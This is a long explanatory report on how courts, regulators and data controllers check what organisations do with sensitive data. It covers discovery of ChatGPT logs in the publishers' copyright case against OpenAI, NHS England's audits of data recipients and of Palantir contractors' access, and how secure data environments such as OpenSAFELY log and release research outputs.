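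The public version of the motion redacts the most important testimony, so outsiders cannot judge how far Monaco contradicted what OpenAI had told the court. OpenAI replied in August that the publishers were trying to "rewrite history" (MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026)) and called its conduct routine for a heavily contested case. It had said earlier that the Giraffe tool could not do what the publishers wanted. Whoever is right, the publishers probably would not have discovered the project through the inspection room alone. They learned of it from documents and testimony.

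### The orders on chat logs

The publishers also wanted to know how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles for users, which meant looking at users' conversations, some of which OpenAI was routinely deleting. On 13 May 2025 Wang, in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025), ordered OpenAI to keep all the output logs it would otherwise delete, including conversations that users had deleted. The duty to keep new logs ended that autumn by agreement between the two sides, with some exceptions.

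The publishers had asked for a sample of 120 million conversations. OpenAI argued for a smaller one because of the cost, and the two sides settled on 20 million as a first step. OpenAI spent about two and a half months removing personal details from the sample but declined to hand over all of it. Wang ordered it to do so on 7 November 2025, pointing out that Anthropic had been ordered to produce all five million records in a similar sample in a case brought by music publishers. The district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld her order on 5 January 2026.

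By then OpenAI had produced the logs, but it had used an AI tool to make 19 billion redactions, or roughly a thousand per conversation. Wang called the result "unusable", and OpenAI supplied a more readable version on 22 January, a week before the deadline for gathering evidence. The publishers also say the sample was skewed. OpenAI had replaced more than a million of the chosen conversations because it had deleted them, and another 731,402 because of what it called a processing error.

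In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce a further 88 million logs from before it installed a filter to stop ChatGPT repeating protected text (Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026)). Most of these appear to be the 78 million Giraffe conversations the publishers had sought. In May OpenAI told the publishers that those conversations had been on the inspection machine for over a year.

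### The harm to users

OpenAI's strongest objection was that the inspection would invade people's privacy. OpenAI (2025) argued that more than 99.99% of the 20 million conversations had nothing to do with the claim that ChatGPT was copying articles, and that the publishers had conceded this. That would leave fewer than 2,000 relevant conversations, which OpenAI offered to search for and hand over. In an earlier letter, it said no court would make Google give up millions of irrelevant Gmail messages (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*). It also said that the Anthropic order set no precedent, because Anthropic had volunteered its records.

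OpenAI objected, and so did Techdirt's *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats* (2025), which complained that nobody had asked or told the users and doubted that removing names would protect them. People type all sorts of things into a chatbot, and a conversation can identify its author even without a name.

Wang answered that OpenAI had not explained why its own removal of personal details and the court's confidentiality order were inadequate. She also held that conversations that did not reproduce an article could still be relevant because they might bear on OpenAI's defence of *fair use*, the US copyright rule that permits some copying without permission. Stein agreed, adding that users had voluntarily given OpenAI their conversations, so their privacy interest was weaker than that of people whose phone calls the government had secretly recorded. He also counted the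 reduction from billions of logs to 20 million as a safeguard (Pearl Cohen's *OpenAI Must Produce Millions of User Conversation Logs in Discovery*).

I would add a reason that neither judge seems to have relied on.

If OpenAI had run the search, the company under suspicion would have decided which conversations the publishers saw. The redactions show that a company can also protect privacy so thoroughly that the evidence becomes useless.

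Stein's reasoning would be harder to apply to patient records. Unlike ChatGPT's users, who chose to send their messages to OpenAI, the Royal Free's patients did not choose to share their records with DeepMind, and most had probably never heard of it. A court might still let experts inspect such records under strict conditions, but it would need a justification other than voluntary disclosure.

### Where the case stood in December 2026

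Both sides have asked the court to decide major issues without a trial. In its October brief, OpenAI said its expert had found 24 word-for-word reproductions in the 20 million conversations, and that the publishers' experts had found similarly tiny rates (PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026)). The publishers want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample because of the deletions and replacements. OpenAI says the Giraffe conversations come from the same pool of data as the sample.

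The argument over training has shifted from whether OpenAI used the articles to whether it was allowed to. OpenAI says the training was fair use, but it still disputes some of the facts. For example, it denies bypassing paywalls and says it used a blocklist to filter out the publishers' websites.

The lawsuit has also produced evidence of what people at OpenAI were thinking, a kind of evidence nobody obtained from DeepMind. Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over parts of its president's journal. In messages unsealed by September 2026, the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, wrote that publishers faced an "existential threat" from AI products that were "largely substitutive" (Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Unsealed OpenAI emails bolster NYT copyright case*).

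The publishers, who say that OpenAI infringed 10.8 million works, were still waiting for a ruling in early November (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). By early December, the court appears not to have issued that ruling or decided the request for sanctions.

### Why the publishers got further

The publishers' first advantage was the kind of harm they alleged. Copying an article without permission infringes copyright unless a defence such as fair use applies, so the Times did not have to show what OpenAI did with the copy afterwards. It could also gather evidence before it sued. Its complaint included examples of ChatGPT reproducing its articles, which anybody could have collected by using the product. A patient has no comparable way to find out whether a hospital's software was trained on their scan.

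Two other news sites, Raw Story and AlterNet, sued OpenAI for allegedly removing copyright information from their articles in its training data. A judge dismissed the claims in November 2024 because the sites had not shown a specific harm, and Dinerstein lost for a similar reason.

The publishers also sued on their own behalf. Each could point to its own articles, so no judge had to consider a hypothetical weakest member of a group of 1.6 million. They could also afford the litigation, which by their own count had involved at least fourteen motions and eleven hearings by July 2026.

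OpenAI asked the court to dismiss parts of the Times's case in February 2024, but Stein did not rule until April 2025, when he dismissed some claims and let the main ones continue. The publishers' experts had started searching the training data five months before that ruling. Courts sometimes put discovery on hold until they rule on such a request, and if Stein's court had done so, the inspection would have started much later.

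A hospital would face fewer of these obstacles than its patients because it is a single claimant, has a contract, and knows which records it sent. But a hospital that suspects its AI supplier of misusing data would have to admit that it may have given its patients' records to a company it should not have trusted. It could also be sued itself, as the university was alongside Google in the Chicago case.

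## What routine audits and log reviews find in NHS data systems

An organisation that shares patient data can include a right of inspection in the contract and use it routinely to check what recipients do with the data, rather than waiting for a scandal or lawsuit. NHS England does this with the universities, companies and research programmes that receive its national datasets, and it publishes the results under the recipients' names. It also reviews the access logs of a system it runs itself, but it does not appear to publish the findings.

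### How NHS England audits the recipients of its data

Anyone who wants the data must first sign a framework contract and a data sharing agreement. These set out what the recipient may use the data for, where it may store them, what security it must have, and who may see them. According to NHS England's *Data Sharing Audits*, auditors check whether the recipient is following both documents and its own policies.

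Recent audits lasted four to ten days, and the auditors interviewed staff by video call. They classify their findings. An *agreement nonconformity* is a failure to meet the contract or the agreement, an *organisation nonconformity* is a failure to follow the recipient's own rules, and an *observation* is a weakness that could lead to a nonconformity if the recipient does not address it. NHS England stresses that a nonconformity does not necessarily mean that anyone broke data protection law or put patients' privacy at risk.

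The auditors then rate the overall risk as low, medium, high or critical, depending on the findings and the type of data. The recipient confirms that the report is accurate and draws up an action plan. Some months later, the auditors may carry out a *post-audit review* to check whether the recipient has fixed the faults.

NHS England can suspend a recipient's access, make it destroy the data after a significant breach, or report it to the ICO. NHS England weighs any penalty against the possible harm to patient care. That is reasonable in each case, but it gives the recipients that hospitals depend on most the least reason to fear losing the data.

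### Four recent audits

Our Future Health is a research programme that aims to recruit up to five million adults across the UK. Its agreement covers fourteen identifiable NHS datasets. NHS England audited it in December 2024, rated the risk low and recorded three agreement nonconformities. The most important concerned *privileged access*, the extra permissions that technical staff need to run a system. In many of the programme's systems these permissions expired automatically. In others nobody had scheduled a review, so staff could keep the permissions after they stopped needing them.

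When the auditors followed up between June and August 2025, the programme had checked the privileged accounts by hand and found no evidence of misuse. It expected to have automatic expiry in all the relevant systems by the end of the year. NHS England closed the finding on that basis, before the programme had finished the work. The only finding it left open was that a document on handling security incidents was still a draft.

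Beamtree UK is the closest of the four to an AI supplier. It is building a platform that uses hospital records to forecast trends and compare hospitals' performance. NHS England (2026) audited the company in May 2026 and again rated the risk low. Hospitals could download their own patient-level records from the platform. The two sides had discussed this when Beamtree applied, but the agreement did not mention it. The settings for how long Beamtree's cloud supplier kept the data also didn't match Beamtree's own policy.

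The same month, auditors rated a bowel cancer research group at the University of Oxford as medium risk. NHS England (2026) found that the group had processed data outside the UK, which its agreement did not allow, and had not told NHS England. The group corrected this during the audit. It was also allowed to pass data to other organisations under sub-licences if it audited them and published a list of them, but it had done neither. NHS England was relying on Oxford to check these organisations, and did not learn until it audited Oxford that nobody was checking them.

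NHS England (2026) noted in June that the agreement for the University of Leeds, which runs a register of cancer in children and young people, was out of date. It named a computing environment, a supplier and a geographical limit that no longer matched the university's arrangements. Leeds had already applied for a new agreement. Staff also approved access to the university's secure research environment without a documented process. The auditors suggested a formal process but did not require it, and rated the risk low.

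These audits are useful because they compare paperwork with practice, but they are weaker on the claims outsiders care about most. In all four reports, the auditors wrote that the recipient had "confirmed" it used the data only for the agreed purpose, which is the recipient's own assurance. Such confirmations may be worth little. In the Oxford report, the university confirms that all processing and storage took place in the UK, about a page after the auditors' finding that some took place elsewhere. The confirmation probably describes the position after the group had corrected the problem, but the report does not say so.

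All four recipients also had thin or scattered records of which NHS data they held. A recipient without a full inventory can't show that it has deleted everything. None of the published findings covers any models trained on the data, even at Beamtree, whose product makes predictions.

The audit reports are *exception reports*, which list only problems, so it's hard to know what else the auditors checked and found satisfactory. A reader of the Beamtree report can't tell whether the auditors examined the access logs and found nothing wrong or never opened them. NHS England adds a disclaimer to each original audit report that the auditors saw only a sample of the recipient's activities and could not observe some controls by video.

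### How many breaches, and what happened next

The framework contract also requires recipients to tell NHS England about data breaches. Baroness Merron (2026), a health minister, told Parliament in March that NHS England had received ten such reports since it merged in March 2023 with NHS Digital, which previously ran the national datasets. There were none in the rest of 2023, three in 2024, five in 2025 and two so far in 2026.

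Ten reports in three years could mean that recipients are careful or that they don't report incidents. The audits give some reason to suspect underreporting, because written incident procedures at three of the four recipients left out the duty to notify NHS England. The auditors classed this omission as an observation at Our Future Health and Beamtree but as an agreement nonconformity at Leeds, so counts of nonconformities are probably also unreliable for comparing recipients.

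The government does not collect the number of patient data breaches across the NHS, and NHS organisations do not have to report them to the health department (Parallel Parliament). NHS England does not appear to publish how often it has withdrawn a recipient's access to data.

In 2022 the BMJ, a medical journal, reviewed seven years of NHS Digital's audit reports, the best-known attempt to total their findings. Drug companies, NHS commissioners and universities had repeatedly broken their data sharing agreements, according to a summary by the security company Digital Guardian. The summary described hundreds of "patient data breaches", but many of these were probably breaches of contract, such as an inadequate register of data, rather than leaks. All four of the recent audits also found at least one nonconformity with the data sharing agreement, so a high count of breaches may reflect the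 number of terms in the agreements more than the danger posed by the recipients.

The better criticism concerns the follow-up to audits. For NHS Digital's *Post audit review* of the drug company GSK, one of the organisations the BMJ named, reviewers assessed GSK's corrections from their desks, using evidence that GSK and its supplier sent between January and April 2022. The campaign group medConfidential complained that no recipient had received "any lasting sanction". Its main example was Harvey Walsh, which supplied analysis of hospital data. NHS Digital found the company in breach of contract in 2016, and an audit published the following year appeared to show at least four breaches of the Data Protection Act.

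Since the BMJ's investigation, NHS England has twice rewritten its audit guide, most recently in April 2026, and it publishes reports monthly. In July 2026 it released four audits and one follow-up review (NHS England, *Data sharing audits 2026*, 2026). But auditors still seem to work mostly by video, a practice they adopted in 2020, and they still rely heavily on documents that the recipient chooses to send.

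The auditor has also changed, from NHS Digital to NHS England. NHS Digital collected data and released them to others, but NHS England also plans and manages health services, so it wants to use the data itself. The government saw the risk when it merged the two. In *NHS England's protection of patient data* (2023), the Department of Health and Social Care told NHS England to keep the people who use the data separate from those who give assurance about the data. NHS England also had to put its own requests for identifiable data through "as rigorous a process of review, assurance and scrutiny" as requests from outside. The error in NHS England's own paperwork for the Federated Data Platform came three years later.

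### The contractors missing from the paperwork

The error concerned the National Data Integration Tenant, a separate area of the platform. NHS England uses it to collect and check national data and remove identifying details before passing the data to other systems for analysis, so the tenant holds identifiable records. It has only a few datasets so far, including those on cancer waiting times and on virtual wards, which care for patients at home. NHS England intends the tenant to replace many of the more than 25 separate routes it now uses to collect data, so decisions about who can access the tenant will eventually affect far more people.

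NHS England approved the tenant's impact assessment in July 2025. According to NHS England's *FDP Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA)* (2025), the tenant was "only accessible by approved staff within NHS England". The document went through about twenty versions. The National Data Guardian commented in April 2025 and the ICO by mid-May, and NHS England's data protection officer and its director of privacy and information governance also reviewed it. It lists fifteen risks, all of which NHS England rated low after safeguards.

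These reviewers had a reason to ask who had access. Elsewhere in the DPIA, NHS England named Palantir as a processor of the personal data in the tenant. A company can supply and host software without its staff opening the records, so this isn't quite a contradiction. Still, someone could have asked how Palantir would maintain a system that none of its engineers could enter.

Outside companies' access to patient data became public through the press. In April 2026, NHS staff raised concerns that Palantir engineers had NHS email accounts. In May, Digital Health News reported that NHS England was giving staff from Palantir and other companies "unlimited access" to identifiable patient data while they worked on the platform. Louis Mosley, the executive vice chair of Palantir UK, replied that the phrase came from a technical design document and described a permission inside one environment, not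 access to all NHS patient data (Digital Health News, *Data guardian seeks clarification on Palantir patient data access*, 2026). Mosley's point about scale was fair, but that environment was the integration tenant, from which the data protection impact assessment (DPIA) excluded outsiders.

So many members of the public then wrote to the National Data Guardian, Dr Nicola Byrne, that she could not answer them individually. She asked NHS England to explain.

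In its *Response to the National Data Guardian's request for clarification*, NHS England admitted the error and apologised for "any confusion". Three Palantir engineers had administrative access, which they used to configure the platform, maintain its security and provide round-the-clock support. As of 15 June 2026, another 33 engineers from several suppliers had more limited access, each for a particular project. Engineers in the tenant could reach identifiable records, though NHS England said they did not do so routinely.

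NHS England treated this as a mistake in a document, not a failure of its access controls, which it described as follows:

- Every account is limited in time, tied to a role and granted for a specific purpose.
- Staff and contractors must pass government vetting.
- A senior official approves administrative access for people outside NHS England, and someone must confirm every three months that they still need it.
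- An NHS England team inspects the audit logs every month to see what actions people have taken.
- Suppliers may not use the data for their own purposes.

If these controls worked as described, the engineers' access was much more restricted than "unlimited" suggests. But NHS England also said it was reviewing permissions to reduce suppliers' access wherever this was safe and practical, so it must have thought some of them might have more access than they needed.

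Byrne updated her statement on 28 July, after NHS England had told her that the contractors' access was technically necessary. She replied that, as an independent body with no part in running the platform, her office was "not in a position to independently verify" this (National Data Guardian). She could ask questions and obtain a public apology, but she could not find out whether 36 people needed access.

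The error came to light before the government had decided whether to extend Palantir's contract, a decision due by December 2026. The consortium that Palantir leads began work in March 2024 on a three-year term that could be extended to seven. Two parliamentary committees had recommended letting the contract end in March 2027 (Powell, *What's happening with the NHS Federated Data Platform?*, 2026). In October Byrne advised the health minister to give public and professional trust substantial weight when evaluating suppliers, but she did not recommend ending or extending the contract (National Data Guardian, *NDG advises minister on public and professional trust in the FDP*, 2026).

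### What the monthly log review could show

The tenant has its own audit log, separate from those of the rest of the platform. Someone inspecting it each month should be able to see which accounts had been active and what they had done. That would be good evidence on access, and could almost by itself settle NHS England's claim that contractors don't routinely open patient data. If the claim is true, the log should record few instances of them doing so. NHS England has not published the number, although it could do so without revealing anything about a patient.

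The log is weaker evidence that access was necessary. An entry might show that an engineer opened a table of cancer patients, but not whether the engineer could have fixed the fault without doing so. Reviewers would need the support ticket and someone with enough technical knowledge to judge it. The log could record downloads, which NHS England disables by default, but not what an engineer had copied down from a screen.

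Another question is who monitors the administrators. Ahmed (2026), another health minister, told Parliament in April that the supplier's own platform team and the NHS Cyber Security Operations Centre monitored the platform's logs for malicious activity. An MP had asked what independent external scrutiny the supplier received. Ahmed called the platform "independently auditable" and pointed to NHS England's right to audit under the contract, but did not name anyone outside the NHS and its suppliers who had audited it. NHS England has not said whether the three engineers who maintain the platform's security could also change what the log records. That would matter less with a tamper-evident log, in which any later alteration can be detected.

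The team looked at the logs every month but didn't notice that the DPIA was wrong. If the contractors were using their accounts, the logs contained evidence of the error. NHS England has not explained why the team missed it, but there are a few likely reasons.

One explanation is that nothing looked suspicious. The contractors had permission, and people who inspect logs usually look for actions that go beyond someone's permissions. Authorised work by an engineer would not stand out, even if a public document said there were no such engineers. To spot the problem, someone would have had to compare the list of account holders with the DPIA, which may not have been part of anyone's job.

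The people who granted access may also not have told the people who wrote the DPIA. NHS England said it was strengthening its "change notification processes", which suggests this was at least part of the problem.

Another possibility is that the monthly reviews started late. When NHS England approved the DPIA, it had not yet written the procedures for approving, monitoring and revoking access. In the meantime, one official was solely responsible for approving each user, and the team had until November 2025 to describe how it would review access. NHS England hasn't said when the monthly reviews began or when the first contractor gained access. Without those dates, nobody outside the organisation can tell whether the DPIA was wrong from the start or became wrong later.

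### For and against letting the controller check

There is a good case for leaving routine checks to the organisation that shares the data. It wrote the agreement, so it knows what to look for. It can inspect far more often than a regulator and can threaten to stop sharing the data. Using outside inspectors would also mean giving more people access to some of the same sensitive records and logs. Oxford brought its processing back within the UK during a four-day audit, probably faster than any regulator could have managed.

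NHS Digital published audit reports that named recipients and listed many of their faults, and the BMJ and medConfidential based their criticisms largely on these reports. An auditor that wanted to protect its reputation would hardly publish them, so these auditors were not covering up for recipients either.

The weakness is in how the controller responds to audit findings. NHS England calls the recipients its "customers" and approved their projects. It wants the research to continue and would be embarrassed to have trusted the wrong organisation, so it has reasons to accept a promise to do better. Its decision to close the finding on privileged access at Our Future Health was probably harmless, but it is reasonable to ask how often it accepts a plan instead of a completed repair.

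The Federated Data Platform is a harder case because NHS England was vouching for itself. When it audited Leeds, it was an outsider comparing the university's agreement with what the university did, and it found that the two no longer matched. The same kind of audit of the integration tenant would very likely have uncovered the contractors. But when NHS England reviews its own logs and tells the public that all is well, it is giving assurance rather than independent verification, however careful the review.

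As a modest remedy, NHS England could publish audits of its own systems in the same form as its audits of universities, with the findings, the risk rating and a deadline for fixing each fault. It would still be vouching for itself, but journalists and campaigners could check the audits against what staff tell them, as they did with the DPIA. Verification would require someone outside NHS England to see the account list and the logs. The ICO has the power to demand them, but the National Data Guardian does not.

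The government plans to move these duties again. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Health Bill data and digital functions fact sheet* (2026) describes a bill that would transfer NHS England's data functions to the Secretary of State, who would exercise them through the department. If the audits move too, the department that writes the guidance on protecting patient data would also run the systems and check the organisations that receive the data.

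## How secure data environments work and what their records show

Universities and companies have often held their copies of the data for years by the time NHS England's auditors reach them. A *secure data environment*, also called a trusted research environment, removes the need for those copies. The records stay on a platform that the health service controls, approved analysts log in to work on them, and only their results leave. The health service then holds the logs that a company would otherwise hold.

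### Why England moved away from sending out copies

The best-known argument for the change in England is the Goldacre Review, which the government commissioned in 2021 and published in April 2022. Ben Goldacre, a doctor who directs the Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science at Oxford University, led it. The Review argued that pseudonymisation protects detailed medical records poorly. For example, someone who knows when a woman gave birth to each of her children may be able to pick out her record without her name. Each extra copy of the records creates another place where this could happen, and the sender can't see what is done with it.

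The Review recommended that the NHS move analysis into a small number of secure environments and phase out sending copies of data as those environments became good enough to replace them. It also recommended that analysts publish their code and that the NHS spend more on the people who prepare data and build platforms. Goldacre had an interest in these recommendations because his institute had already built such a platform, OpenSAFELY, but the argument against sending out copies holds regardless of that interest.

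Two months later, the government made secure environments the default in its health data strategy. England then set up one national environment and a network of regional ones, more than the Review proposed. The move is incomplete. NHS England audited the universities of Oxford and Leeds in 2026, and both held NHS data on systems outside its control. In 2025 the government and the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, promised up to £600 million for a Health Data Research Service to simplify access. The service had a chair and a chief executive by January 2026, according to oversight group minutes published by OpenSAFELY (2026).

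### One project in NHS England's environment

Most British environments follow the *Five Safes*, a framework that the Office for National Statistics developed for its own data laboratory. Its five headings turn a general worry about safety into questions that someone can answer separately, as the Five Safes website sets out:

- *Safe projects*: is this a lawful, ethical and sensible use of the data?
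- *Safe people*: can the users be trusted to handle the data properly?
- *Safe data*: could someone identify a person from the data themselves?
- *Safe settings*: does the platform prevent misuse and mistakes?
- *Safe outputs*: could the results reveal anything about an individual?

Suppose a university team wants to know how many adults in each age group have heart disease. In NHS England's national environment, its project would go roughly like this:

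1. The team applies to NHS England's Data Access Request Service. Staff vet the applicants and their purpose and check that the project is legal (NHS England's *Transparency Notice*). The Advisory Group for Data, which includes independent members, advises on many applications.
2. If NHS England approves, it signs a data sharing agreement with the university.
3. The named researchers log in and see the datasets that the agreement covers. The records have no names, but each patient still has their own rows.
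4. The researchers analyse the records with the software on the platform. If they want to bring in their own data or code, the operator must check it first, under the national guidelines reproduced in *Secure Data Environments*.
5. They submit every file they want to take out for *output checking*, in which staff look for anything that could identify a patient. NHS England normally takes 48 hours.
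6. Once the staff approve the files, the researchers download them.

The output check is the only point where someone inspects what the researchers produced, and NHS England has recently loosened it in two ways. It removed a limit of 1,000 rows or 30 columns on each request and said it would monitor the effect on its staff (NHS England's *Output your results*). It has also let the Department of Health and Social Care check some of its own results, for example when a decision can't wait 48 hours (NHS England's *Department for Health and Social Care access*). The department must meet the same standards, but because it also wants the file, its statement that the file is safe is only an assurance.

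A researcher in this environment could look up someone they know. The platform might log the query, but it would look much like any other. Nothing prevents the researcher from writing down what is on the screen.

### How OpenSAFELY runs a study

OpenSAFELY avoids this problem by not showing researchers individual patient records. The Bennett Institute built it in 2020, at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, with TPP and EMIS (now Optum), the two companies that store most of England's GP records. The records stay in the companies' data centres and researchers send code there, which is a form of *remote analysis*.

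The heart disease team would begin by writing a *dataset definition* in ehrQL, a language that the institute designed for querying health records. With the set-up lines left out, it might read:

```
age = patients.age_on("2026-03-31")
heart_events = clinical_events.where(
    clinical_events.snomedct_code.is_in(heart_disease_codes))

dataset.define_population(age >= 21)
dataset.age = age
dataset.heart_disease = heart_events.exists_for_patient()
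```

The definition selects everyone aged 21 or over. For each person, it retrieves their age and whether a GP ever recorded one of the heart disease codes on the team's list.

The team tests this code on its own computer against *dummy data*, invented patients that the software generates at random. The dummy table has the right columns and follows basic logic, such as having no diagnoses dated before birth, but it is not meant to be realistic. In the sample in OpenSAFELY's *Generate a dummy dataset*, seven of the ten patients have their sex recorded as "intersex" or "unknown". The team can still use the data to check whether the code runs, without learning anything about real people.

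The team also writes a script that turns the patient table into counts by age band, and a configuration file that lists both steps in order. In this file, the team labels the patient table "highly sensitive" and the counts "moderately sensitive" (OpenSAFELY's *Running ehrQL* includes a similar two-step study). The team then puts the code on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code, and submits the job.

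OpenSAFELY translates the definition for each company's database and runs it there. The patient table stays on a server that the researchers cannot access. The counts go to a separate server, where the researchers can view them through a tool called Airlock but cannot yet take them out.

The researchers choose the labels themselves, so a dishonest researcher might label the patient table "moderately sensitive" to read it. Airlock would make this harder by automatically restricting very large files and certain file types. The false label would also be in the code, where other people could find it.

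### From raw counts to a released table

Before asking for the counts to be released, the team must hide small numbers, because a count of one or two may point to a person. The rules in OpenSAFELY's *Applying statistical disclosure control* are to redact every count of 7 or fewer, round the others to the nearest 5, and work out the totals again. Its example uses invented figures for heart disease:

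| Age band | Heart disease, true count | Heart disease, released | Population, true count | Population, released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21–30 | 3 | [REDACTED] | 18 | 20 |
| 31–40 | 8 | 10 | 23 | 25 |
| 41–50 | 16 | 15 | 31 | 30 |
| 51+ | 23 | 25 | 44 | 45 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 116 | 120 |

If the team redacted only the 3 and released the other true counts and the true total, anyone could subtract 8, 16 and 23 from 50 and get the 3 back.

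OpenSAFELY chose 7 as its redaction threshold to correct a mistake in its earlier rule, which redacted counts of 5 or fewer and rounded the rest to the nearest 5. A released "5" could therefore only have been a 6 or a 7. Under the present rule, the smallest number that can appear is 10, which covers 8 to 12, as wide a range as any other released count covers.

Survival curves and similar rates can't be calculated if counts are left blank, so researchers can group counts in bands of six and give each band one value. Counts from 1 to 6 become 3, and counts from 7 to 12 become 9.

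Comparing two tables is harder to guard against. If the team reran the study with one more diagnosis code, the difference between the old and new tables might show how many patients had that code, possibly only a few. Rounding hides most such differences. When it doesn't, the team may have to wait until enough patients have joined or left the practices.

The team then asks for the table's release and explains what it shows and what has been hidden. Two trained checkers separately mark each file as approved, approved subject to a change, or rejected. They see only the results, not the patient records. Once both approve, the team can collect the table from a website.

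### What the public log shows and what it leaves out

OpenSAFELY's public website shows who requested each job, when it ran, and who released which outputs and when. It also links to the code, so an outsider who suspects the heart disease team of studying something else could read exactly what the team requested from the database. The code shows which diagnoses the researchers looked for and what they did with them, though it does not reveal every motive.

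Researchers may keep their code private while they develop it, but must make it public once they share results (Bennett Institute's *The past, present and future of OpenSAFELY* (2024)). Released files also stay private until publication (OpenSAFELY's *Releasing research outputs from the Level 4 server*). So for a while, the public may know that a job ran and a file was released without being able to read the code or the file.

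The larger gap concerns the people who run the platform. A small number of Oxford developers can open the pseudonymised records directly to maintain the system. According to OpenSAFELY's *Type One Opt Outs*, their activity appears only in the GP software companies' database audit files, not on the public website. OpenSAFELY also has no technical way to stop them from reaching the records of patients who have told their GP not to share data beyond their own care. It says such access is never for research, which is probably true, but outsiders have to take it on trust. Palantir's engineers had similar access to the Federated Data Platform, but OpenSAFELY disclosed its developers' access in its own documentation.

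The institute also runs the website that hosts the log, and OpenSAFELY's documentation does not describe the log as tamper-evident. TPP and Optum are well placed to check it because they hold their own records of what ran on their databases. An auditor could compare those records with the public log to see whether any jobs were missing from it.

### Scale, new uses and evaluation

By spring 2026, analysts at 30 organisations had used OpenSAFELY on more than 200 projects, which had led to over 100 published outputs (OpenSAFELY (2026)). At the end of 2024 it covered 58 million GP records. During a pilot phase between 2021 and 2023, 50 projects made over 10,000 job requests, an average of about 200 each, so reading the log of requests takes a lot of work. There does not seem to be a published case of an outsider catching misuse through the log. This may be because there was no misuse or because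 few people read it.

Researchers could use the platform only for questions about Covid-19 until February 2026, when NHS England opened it to other subjects under a pilot that runs until the end of March 2027. More than 80% of GP practices had agreed to take part by January. In August a group of GP representatives supported four of the new projects, including a University of Nottingham study of tests for bowel cancer and a London council's work on care for dying patients, according to NHS England's *Profession Advisory Group (PAG)* (2026).

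The government's directions for the pilot do not normally require projects to apply the national data opt-out, though researchers can choose to. The argument for not applying it is that no researcher receives a confidential record, but some patients who opted out may still be surprised that their data is used.

Approval for a new project is less transparent than the analysis that follows. In March, NHS England's Advisory Group for Data backed a study of pharmacy services but complained that the application didn't say exactly which data the team would use. It declined to support a study of pregnancy records for now, partly because the scope was open-ended (NHS England's *Advisory Group for Data (AGD)* (2026)). A month later, NHS England proposed approving requests that met set criteria without consulting the group each time. The group broadly agreed, with a trial on six applications to come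 first (NHS England's *Advisory Group for Data (AGD)* (2026)).

NHS England evaluated the service in December 2025. According to the oversight group's minutes, the report was positive and the Advisory Group for Data endorsed it. NHS England is the data controller and pays for the service, so its evaluation is internal assurance, and nobody appears to have published an independent audit. The oversight group does include some critical members, such as Sam Smith of medConfidential, who attended its meetings in October 2025 and January 2026.

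### Mayo Clinic and the European rules

Mayo Clinic, a large US hospital group, designed its platform for companies. Since 2020 it has let them develop products on de-identified records inside an environment it controls, an approach it calls "data behind glass". Mayo can watch what the companies do there, but outsiders mostly can't, because HIPAA places no restrictions on de-identified data and Mayo does not appear to publish a log of each company's work.

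In June 2026 Mayo Clinic and Microsoft announced that they would build a frontier AI model for healthcare. Mayo is contributing de-identified clinical data and medical expertise, and Microsoft is contributing AI, cloud computing and engineering. Mayo will own the model, and Microsoft plans to offer it to other organisations through its Azure cloud (Healthcare Innovation's *Mayo Clinic, Microsoft Co-Developing Frontier AI Model for Healthcare*). Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, co-wrote DeepMind's reply to the ICO in 2017.

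Ownership gives Mayo more control than the Royal Free had over DeepMind. If Microsoft trains the model where Mayo can see the logs, Mayo could verify which records went into it and whether Microsoft trained anything else on them. But keeping the records in a secure environment protects patients less when the model itself is meant to be used elsewhere, since models can retain some of their training data. Patients would also have to rely on what Mayo told them, and Mayo has a commercial interest in the model.

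The European Union chose to write the rules into law. Its European Health Data Space regulation came into force in March 2025, and most of its provisions on research and other secondary uses apply from March 2029. Each member state must set up a *health data access body* to issue permits, and companies may apply for one to train AI. Permit holders can work with individual-level records only in a *secure processing environment*. The regulation requires the following:

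- The environment must give each user an individual identity and let them reach only the data their permit covers.
- The operator must keep logs that identify who accessed the environment and what they did, for as long as auditors need them. Access logs must last at least a year.
- Users may download only non-personal data, such as anonymous statistics.
- The access body must arrange regular audits, including by third parties, and correct any faults.

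The rule on audits goes further than anything NHS England or Mayo has promised the public. The rule on downloads will be hard to apply to AI because it depends on whether a trained model counts as personal data. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection regulators, said in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. A company might therefore train a model legally and then be unable to download it.

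### What an outsider can check in each design

Here, an outsider is anyone who neither runs nor uses the environment, such as a patient or journalist. Regulators can demand more than other outsiders can.

| Claim | OpenSAFELY | NHS England's environment | Mayo Clinic | European rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Every researcher's job is public; developers' direct access is not | A public register lists approved projects; NHS England holds the logs | Mayo holds the logs | The operator holds the logs, and third-party auditors can examine them |
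| Purpose | The code shows what the researchers asked for, once it is open | The register gives the stated purpose, but not the code | Contracts between companies, mostly private | Public permits give the stated purpose |
| Training | The code would show any model training | Only NHS England can see what users trained | Only Mayo and its partners can see | Auditors could check the logs |
| Export | Releases are public, and the files usually become so | NHS England checks the files | Mayo sets the rules | Only non-personal data may leave |
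| Deletion | Researchers get no patient records to delete | The same, apart from anything an output check missed | The same, but the model remains | The same, if the download rule works |

Deletion is the area that improves most in all four environments, because researchers never receive a copy that they would have to destroy. The operator still has to decide how long to keep the records. For OpenSAFELY, NHS England says it will keep the data for as long as it needs them to run the service (*NHS OpenSAFELY Data Analytics Service pilot*).

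### What the environments cost, and the problem of AI

Output checking takes fairly little staff time. By the end of 2024, OpenSAFELY had trained 45 checkers, who had dealt with 1,100 requests covering 12,700 outputs. Most checks took under half an hour. If that time is per request, two checkers on each would have spent about 1,100 hours in total, less than a year's work for one person. The wait matters more to researchers. Checkers finished most requests in under seven days, but a researcher who spots a mistake in a released table has to start the process again.

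Approval can take longer than applicants are told to expect. Bennett Institute's *OpenSAFELY news* (2026) told applicants for the first round of new projects that they would hear by the end of May. On 11 August, the GP representatives were still considering four applications, probably from that round.

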